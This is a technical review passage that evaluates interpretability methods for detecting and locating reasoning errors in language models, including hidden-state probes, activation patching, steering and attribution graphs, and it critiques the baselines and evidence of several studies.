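If hidden states beat a weak alternative, the gap may say more about the alternative. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* tests this on tasks without long reasoning traces. In the first, a model had to recall the catalogue identifier of a type of cyberattack or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The second used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The baseline combined the prompt, the answer, its format, its text, and signals such as token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers:

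| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

The hidden states have their highest AUROC on the identifier task, where they add the least to the baseline. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, probably in part because the same identifiers could occur in the training and test data. On the multiple-choice questions, removing the token probabilities and repeated answers from Qwen's baseline lowered its AUROC from 0.820 to 0.568. The hidden states' gain over the baseline then rose from 0.029 to 0.257, but the combined classifier got worse. Adding Llama's full written explanations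 to its baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

On multiple choice, hidden states also have a practical advantage that the gain doesn't measure. They did slightly better alone than a baseline that needed six responses to each question.

Two studies of reasoning traces report much larger advantages for hidden states. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted whether the final answer was correct from the hidden state of the first step, with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.197 lower. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe led by more than 0.21 after eight tokens of reasoning, but the baselines were the text's length and the uncertainty about the next token. These baselines carry little or no information about the question, whereas the hidden state can reflect its topic and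 difficulty. He et al. found that most of the early signal in their experiments came from differences between questions. A classifier that also uses the question's text would be a fairer baseline.

Features of the visible text are not always reliable either. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) used patterns such as repeated verification to warn of failures on logic problems before the answer appeared, but the warnings were useful for only some models.

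A control can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, accuracy fell to chance after a correction that included the source dataset. But each type of reasoning came from a single dataset: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for choosing the best explanation. Correcting for the dataset therefore also removed the average difference between the types, so a linear probe would have dropped to about chance even if it had detected reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the correction may remove real signal. Its experiment shows that the data can't separate format from reasoning, but doesn't show that the probe detected only format. The controls in the study by Subhnil and colleagues overlap only partly with correctness, so the AUROC of 0.73 or 0.72 that remains after them is more informative.

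### Position rules for other kinds of error

The best step to guess depends on what counts as the error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a model that solved 27.8% of its problems, and only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that could be located. In about half of those, the equation was in the first step. A rule that always picked the first step would do well at finding these equations but would miss unrecoverable steps that come late in a solution.

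Methods for finding errors in the records of AI agents have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that published accuracies on one set of records range from 0.125 to 0.516, while always choosing the first step gives 0.159, so some methods do worse than a rule that ignores what the records contain. Across five benchmarks, a method clearly beat its position rule in only 6 of 30 comparisons. All six involved judges of mathematical reasoning on ProcessBench, where the position rule found almost no errors. More flexible rules did better on ProcessBench, but the strongest judges still beat them.

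This makes the first invalid step of a mathematical solution a better test of whether a method uses the content of the reasoning. Hidden states could have a larger advantage over these position rules in finding that step than in finding unrecoverable steps. Alvarez and Baheri's student model identified the first error in 34.4% of ProcessBench traces, but showing such an advantage would require comparing it with the rules.

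## Where a difference appears and where an error is caused

Even a probe that reliably beat the length rule would not show what went wrong at the step it picked. "The error is at layer 20" can mean three things: the hidden states there indicate failure (a symptom), changing those states changes the answer (a lever), or the computation first went wrong there, when the layer turned correct inputs into a wrong output (the origin). Probes and deviation distances find symptoms. Finding a lever requires changing the states, and finding an origin also requires knowing what the model should have computed there.

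### A small causal chain

In the example of 5 − 2(3 − 7), the model has to subtract −8 from 5. Imagine that it does this in three layers. Layer 1 stores the first number, a = 5, and the sign of the second, s = −1. Layer 2 computes the signed number p = 8s, and layer 3 computes the result r = a − p. In a failed run, layer 1 stores the wrong sign:

| Quantity | Correct run | Failed run | Difference |
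|---|---|---|---|
| First number a (layer 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sign s (layer 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Signed number p (layer 2) | −8 | 8 | 16 |
| Result r (layer 3) | 13 | −3 | 16 |

Suppose harmless variation can shift any of these quantities by up to 10. The effect of the wrong sign is then too small to distinguish from that variation, so the first detectable difference is at layer 2, even though layer 2 correctly processed the sign it received. Similarly, a divergence layer can come after the layer where the error began.

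Several different changes correct the answer to 13. Setting s to −1 does so, as does setting p to −8, although layer 2 did not cause the error. Setting a to 21 also works, because 21 − 8 = 13, even though a was already correct. Testing on more problems would show that this last change is not a general fix, since for 6 − (−8) it would still give 13 instead of 14. The change at layer 2 would pass that test, because it works on every problem as long as someone supplies the right value of p. An intervention can therefore work reliably at a place that was never faulty.

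### Two prompts that separate at layer 25

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied an error whose signs appear in layers far from those where an intervention can correct it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly when the word "Answer:" followed the question, but chose 9.11 when the question stood between "Q:" and "A:". Because the model wrote no reasoning, Sandoval searched only its layers to locate the error.

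Sandoval first used the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The lens applies the matrix W, which normally turns the last layer's hidden state into token scores, to the hidden state h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · h(ℓ))

Here p(ℓ) is the prediction that would result if all later layers added nothing. An early layer may hold the answer in a form that W does not translate into a token. The lens can therefore first show an answer at a later layer than the one that computed it.

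In the first 24 layers, the model's predictions were similarly uncertain for both prompts. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" became the top prediction for the working prompt, with a probability of 22.2%. For the failing prompt, "9" had a probability of 0.3% and "both" had 36.5%. Sandoval then asks whether layer 25 causes the failure or is only where it first becomes visible.

The failure may not even be visible there, because the wrong answer, 9.11, also begins with "9". The lens shows one prompt leading towards a number and the other towards a word. That difference may reflect the form of the reply more than the comparison of the two decimals.

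### Patching the decimal comparison

Activation patching can test whether a state is a lever. It has four stages:

1. Run the model on a source text and store its hidden states.
2. Start a run on a target text.
3. At a chosen layer ℓ, replace the target's hidden state at token j with the stored state from source token i, so that h_target(j, ℓ) becomes h_source(i, ℓ).
4. Let the later layers and the rest of the generation proceed as usual, and compare the answer with the one from an unpatched run.

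Marks and Tegmark used this technique to swap hidden states between prompts about Toronto and Chicago. Sandoval copied states from the working prompt into the failing one. Replacing whole hidden states around layer 25 turned the output into strings of symbols. This result provides little information about the error, because the patched model could not answer the question at all.

Sandoval then replaced only the output of the attention block and let the feed-forward block process it as usual. This produced the right answer at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11. Patching in the opposite direction at layer 10, from the failing prompt into the working one, produced the error.

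The effective intervention is thus at layer 10, 15 layers before the visible split at layer 25, which suggests that the split is a consequence of the error rather than its cause. But this doesn't show that the error originates at layer 10. The two prompts contain different words, so their hidden states differ from the start, and the attention block at layer 10 may be processing its input correctly. When measured by each layer's direct contribution to the output, the two formats differed most at layer 6.

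The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Sandoval reports that the repair succeeded in all 1,000 trials, but the model always chose its most probable token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same output, and the trials amount to about one observation. Of five pairs of decimals, only two produced the error, and the repair worked for one of them.

Parts of the paper also contradict each other. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 attention heads at layer 10, but the main finding is that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough. An appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works. Sandoval claims to have tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, or about 6.5 million runs in total. Finishing in the stated four to five hours would require at least 360 runs per second, one at a time, far more than a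 model of this size can manage on the stated hardware. The claim about even and odd heads therefore needs independent replication, but the case still shows how a visible split and an effective repair can occur at different layers.

### Moving reasoning tokens into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, applied patching to written reasoning. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Llama answered 84.6% of the problems correctly when prompted to reason step by step and 8.7% when prompted to give only the final number. Qwen's scores were 89.2% and 19.8%.

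For each problem, they took the hidden state of a single token in the written reasoning and patched it into the direct-answer run, at the last token of the prompt and at the same layer. The model then continued on its own. They repeated this for every token of the trace and about half of the layers, and counted a patch as successful if the final answer was right:

| Source of the patched state | Success, Llama | Success, Qwen |
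|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Patching in the state at a verb leads to the right answer more often than patching in the state at a calculated result. This may be because verbs more often prompt the model to write out a full solution. For Llama, patches that led to a full written solution gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led to a bare answer. Verbs led to full solutions in 30.4% of cases, the highest share of any type of token. The patched state often seems to override the instruction not to show steps,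 and the model then solves the problem in writing, so the state need not contain the solution.

The results by position fit this explanation. When the model could write at length after the patch, the best single combination of layer and position in the first quarter of the trace recovered 71% to 80% of the problems, while no combination in a later quarter recovered more than 24%. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Late states may hold something closer to the answer, but not in a consistent place.

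As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of these patches still worked, so the content of the state matters. But a random vector is unlikely to make a model start a worked solution. A state taken from reasoning about a different problem would be a stricter control, because it could restart the reasoning without carrying any information about the current problem.

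### Recovery from failed traces

Llama's written reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 211 of the problems. For 205 of these, at least one patch from the failed trace led to the right answer. These successes may reflect luck rather than a solution that was present all along, because each trace offered many chances. A trace of 180 tokens and 16 layers allows 2,880 patches. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time.

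The share of successful patches is more informative. In the median failed trace, 8.1% of the patches succeeded, which is too many to attribute to this kind of luck. A randomly chosen correct trace had a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one 82% of the time.

In one failed trace, the model was asked how long 720 grams of food would last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. It left out the number of cats and answered 6 days. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched the state at the word "need", about the thirteenth token of that trace, into the direct-answer run. The model then wrote a new solution and got the right answer, 2 days. The patched state probably came from before the mistake, so this recovery resembles a rollout from an early prefix.

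If one point of failure destroyed the information needed for the solution, patches from tokens before it would work and patches from tokens after it would not. In the failed trace that the paper plots, successful patches are instead scattered irregularly, which is evidence against the idea that an error erases the solution from every later state. A single faulty line could still have caused the failure. The direct-answer run that receives the patches contains the problem but not the failed reasoning, so the faulty line is not in the patched model's context. States after that line may therefore be useful in the direct-answer run even if the line caused the failure in its own trace.

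### A signal that did not help to correct errors

In these patching experiments, the researchers searched directly for hidden states that affect the answer, without first identifying a signal that predicts errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* first trained linear probes to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer, then tried to use that signal to raise accuracy.

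*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that a probe on the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning achieves 98% of the full performance. That percentage is the ratio of two AUROCs on a set of 89 problems, 0.787 for the first step (95% confidence interval 0.634 to 0.840) and 0.800 for the last token of the complete trace. On a larger set of 200 held-out problems from MATH-500, a probe on the complete trace reached 0.953. Compared with that figure, the first step's share would be 83%.

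The classifier that used the words of the first step reached 0.590, just below the lower end of the probe's interval. The paper gives no interval for this classifier. It also had at most a few hundred short texts to learn from, which is little for a method based on word frequencies, so the gap may overstate how much information the hidden states add to the text.

In the 3B model, the gap between the average probe scores of wrong and correct traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In the 7B model, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. In the study's interpretation, the early gap reflects an early commitment to a flawed solution, and the growing gap reflects accumulating evidence of error. An early gap could also reflect the difficulty of the problem.

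A comparison of attempts at the same problem supports this doubt. The study sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and, where a problem had both wrong and correct traces, compared their scores. The 3B model had 18 such problems, and the difference was 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.953. For the 14B model, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations. Most of the high AUROC may therefore come from recognising which problems a model tends to fail.

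The study then tried four kinds of intervention. The table gives accuracy without and with each one, except that for the choice among traces it compares a random choice with the probe's:

| Intervention | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's direction, best strength | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Subtract the probe's direction, greatest strength | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Choose the best-scoring of 12 traces | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
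| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patch in states from a correct trace | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blend both states in equal parts | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

None of these methods reliably raised accuracy. Choosing among finished traces and asking for revisions don't change any hidden states, so they can't show whether the signal is causal. The probe's poor choices also cast doubt on whether it detects errors in individual traces. At least one of 12 traces was correct for 88% of the problems with the 3B model and 91% with the 7B model. A probe that could recognise errors in individual traces should often find a correct one, but taking the most common answer did better than using the probe, at 75% for both models. A probe that mostly ranks problems by difficulty would help little in choosing among traces for the same problem.

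The patching test was also too small to establish a gain in accuracy or rule one out. The published percentages are consistent with 23 test cases for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Subtracting the probe's direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be two more correct answers out of 15.

### Poor directions and strengths

The study concludes that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. One can reply that the interventions failed because they moved the hidden states in a poor direction or by the wrong amount. The steering experiments of Sun, He and their colleagues are open to the same reply. In *Hidden Error Awareness*, the formula was

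h′ = h − α(h · w)w

where w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. With α = 1, the formula removes the hidden state's component along w. With α = 8, the greatest strength, it reverses that component and makes it seven times as large, which could easily disrupt the computation.

The weights of a good probe may not point in the direction in which wrong and correct traces differ. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is an error signal plus random noise, and the second is only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. But wrong and correct traces differ on average only in the first number. Steering along the weights would also change the second number, which is unrelated to errors.

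There may also have been a mismatch in scale. The probe learned its weights from hidden states standardised so that every number has the same spread, but the paper's printed steering code applies those weights without standardising first. If the experiments did the same, the steering direction did not accurately represent even what the probe had learned.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show that much better directions exist for individual questions. They extended the patching experiment to 25 tasks. For each question, they separately averaged the states whose patches had succeeded (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻). They rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state at one late layer to point along c⁺ − 0.5c⁻. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, compared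 with 69% and 77% for written reasoning.

No one could obtain these accuracies on new questions, because building the direction requires knowing the right answer. A patch counts as successful only if it leads to that answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all questions of a task, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without rotation. They also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but this didn't help either.

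The reply is therefore partly right, because the failure of one direction doesn't rule out other changes to the hidden states, and for most questions some change does help. But steering with a probe assumes that a single direction separates wrong from correct reasoning on many problems, and these results don't support that assumption. The successful rotations also don't locate an error, because they act at the end of the prompt, before the model has written a step that could be wrong.

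### Graphs of the computation behind a step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) examined how parts of a model influence one another while it writes a reasoning step. Their method produces an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the internal features and input tokens that contributed to it.

The method first replaces each feed-forward block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a trained transcoder. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token. Because so few are active at once, a person can often work out what a feature stands for. At the last token of a step, the method starts from the scores for the next token and works backwards to the features that raised or lowered them, then to the earlier features that influenced those, and finally to the input tokens. Each token,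 feature and output score becomes a node, and each influence becomes a weighted edge. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to a token's score, the edge has a weight of 1.5.

Zhao and colleagues then pruned the graph to the parts that account for about 80% of the influence and summarised it in a list of numbers. These include the number of active features at each layer, the strength of their activations, the uncertainty of the output and the density of connections. A gradient-boosted classifier used the list to predict whether the step was valid.

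They tested it on the model's own solutions to generated Boolean expressions, generated arithmetic and GSM8K problems. For the generated problems, they kept a label only when a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model. They discarded everything after the first wrong step. The AUROCs were:

| Test set | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best other method | Linear probe |
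|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

Wrong steps are so rare that the classifier raises many false alarms even with an AUROC of 0.925. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it must also flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, it would raise about 11 true alarms and 366 false ones.

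The baselines also seem weak. The linear probe averaged the hidden states over each step, and on two of the three test sets it did best on layer 0, before the model had processed anything. The graph classifier had a PR-AUC of 0.143 on GSM8K, while Ni and colleagues' small probe reached 0.673 there with a similar share of wrong steps but a different model and different labels. It is therefore doubtful that a graph detects errors better than a good probe on hidden states.

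The shape of the graph contributed little. Removing the numbers that describe its connections lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 0.883. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs' summaries in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay inside the cloud of correct ones, so a method that looks for unusual distance from correct steps could miss them.

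The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks, so the signs of error they learn on one task mostly do not indicate error on another. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.551 on arithmetic. One trained on Boolean expressions scored 0.444 on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three sets scored 0.905 on arithmetic, just below the specialised classifier, and 0.706 on GSM8K, slightly above the specialised one, but only 0.652 on Boolean expressions.

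A graph built at the last token of a step explains the model's next token, such as a line break. The wrong result is already in the text by then, so a signal in the graph may be a consequence of the error rather than its cause. Zhao and colleagues also built graphs at the last token before each step. Compared with the graphs built at the end of the step, the AUROC was lower for arithmetic (0.860) and Boolean expressions (0.687), but no lower for GSM8K (0.703). Part of the signal therefore precedes the step, though it may reflect how difficult the step will be.

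### Correcting a step by changing one feature

In a case study, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer that Zhao and colleagues associated with multiplication. They returned to the point before the mistake, set the feature to zero and let the model continue. It added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected the model's misreading of a minus sign by strengthening a feature.

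These interventions show that changing a single feature can change the model's output. Zhao and colleagues go further and describe them as evidence that the signatures their classifier detects help cause errors. But a last-layer feature affects next-token scores almost directly. If "Multiply" scored slightly higher than "Add", suppressing the multiplication feature would put "Add" first, whatever had caused the wrong ranking in earlier layers. Blocking the word "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well.

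Two selected successes also don't show how often such corrections work. To find out, one would need to apply the procedure to many flagged steps, count how many it corrects and how many correct steps it spoils, and compare the results with those from changing other active features by the same amount. To find where an error began, one would also have to trace the excessive activation back through the graph to a feature that was wrong even though its inputs were right.
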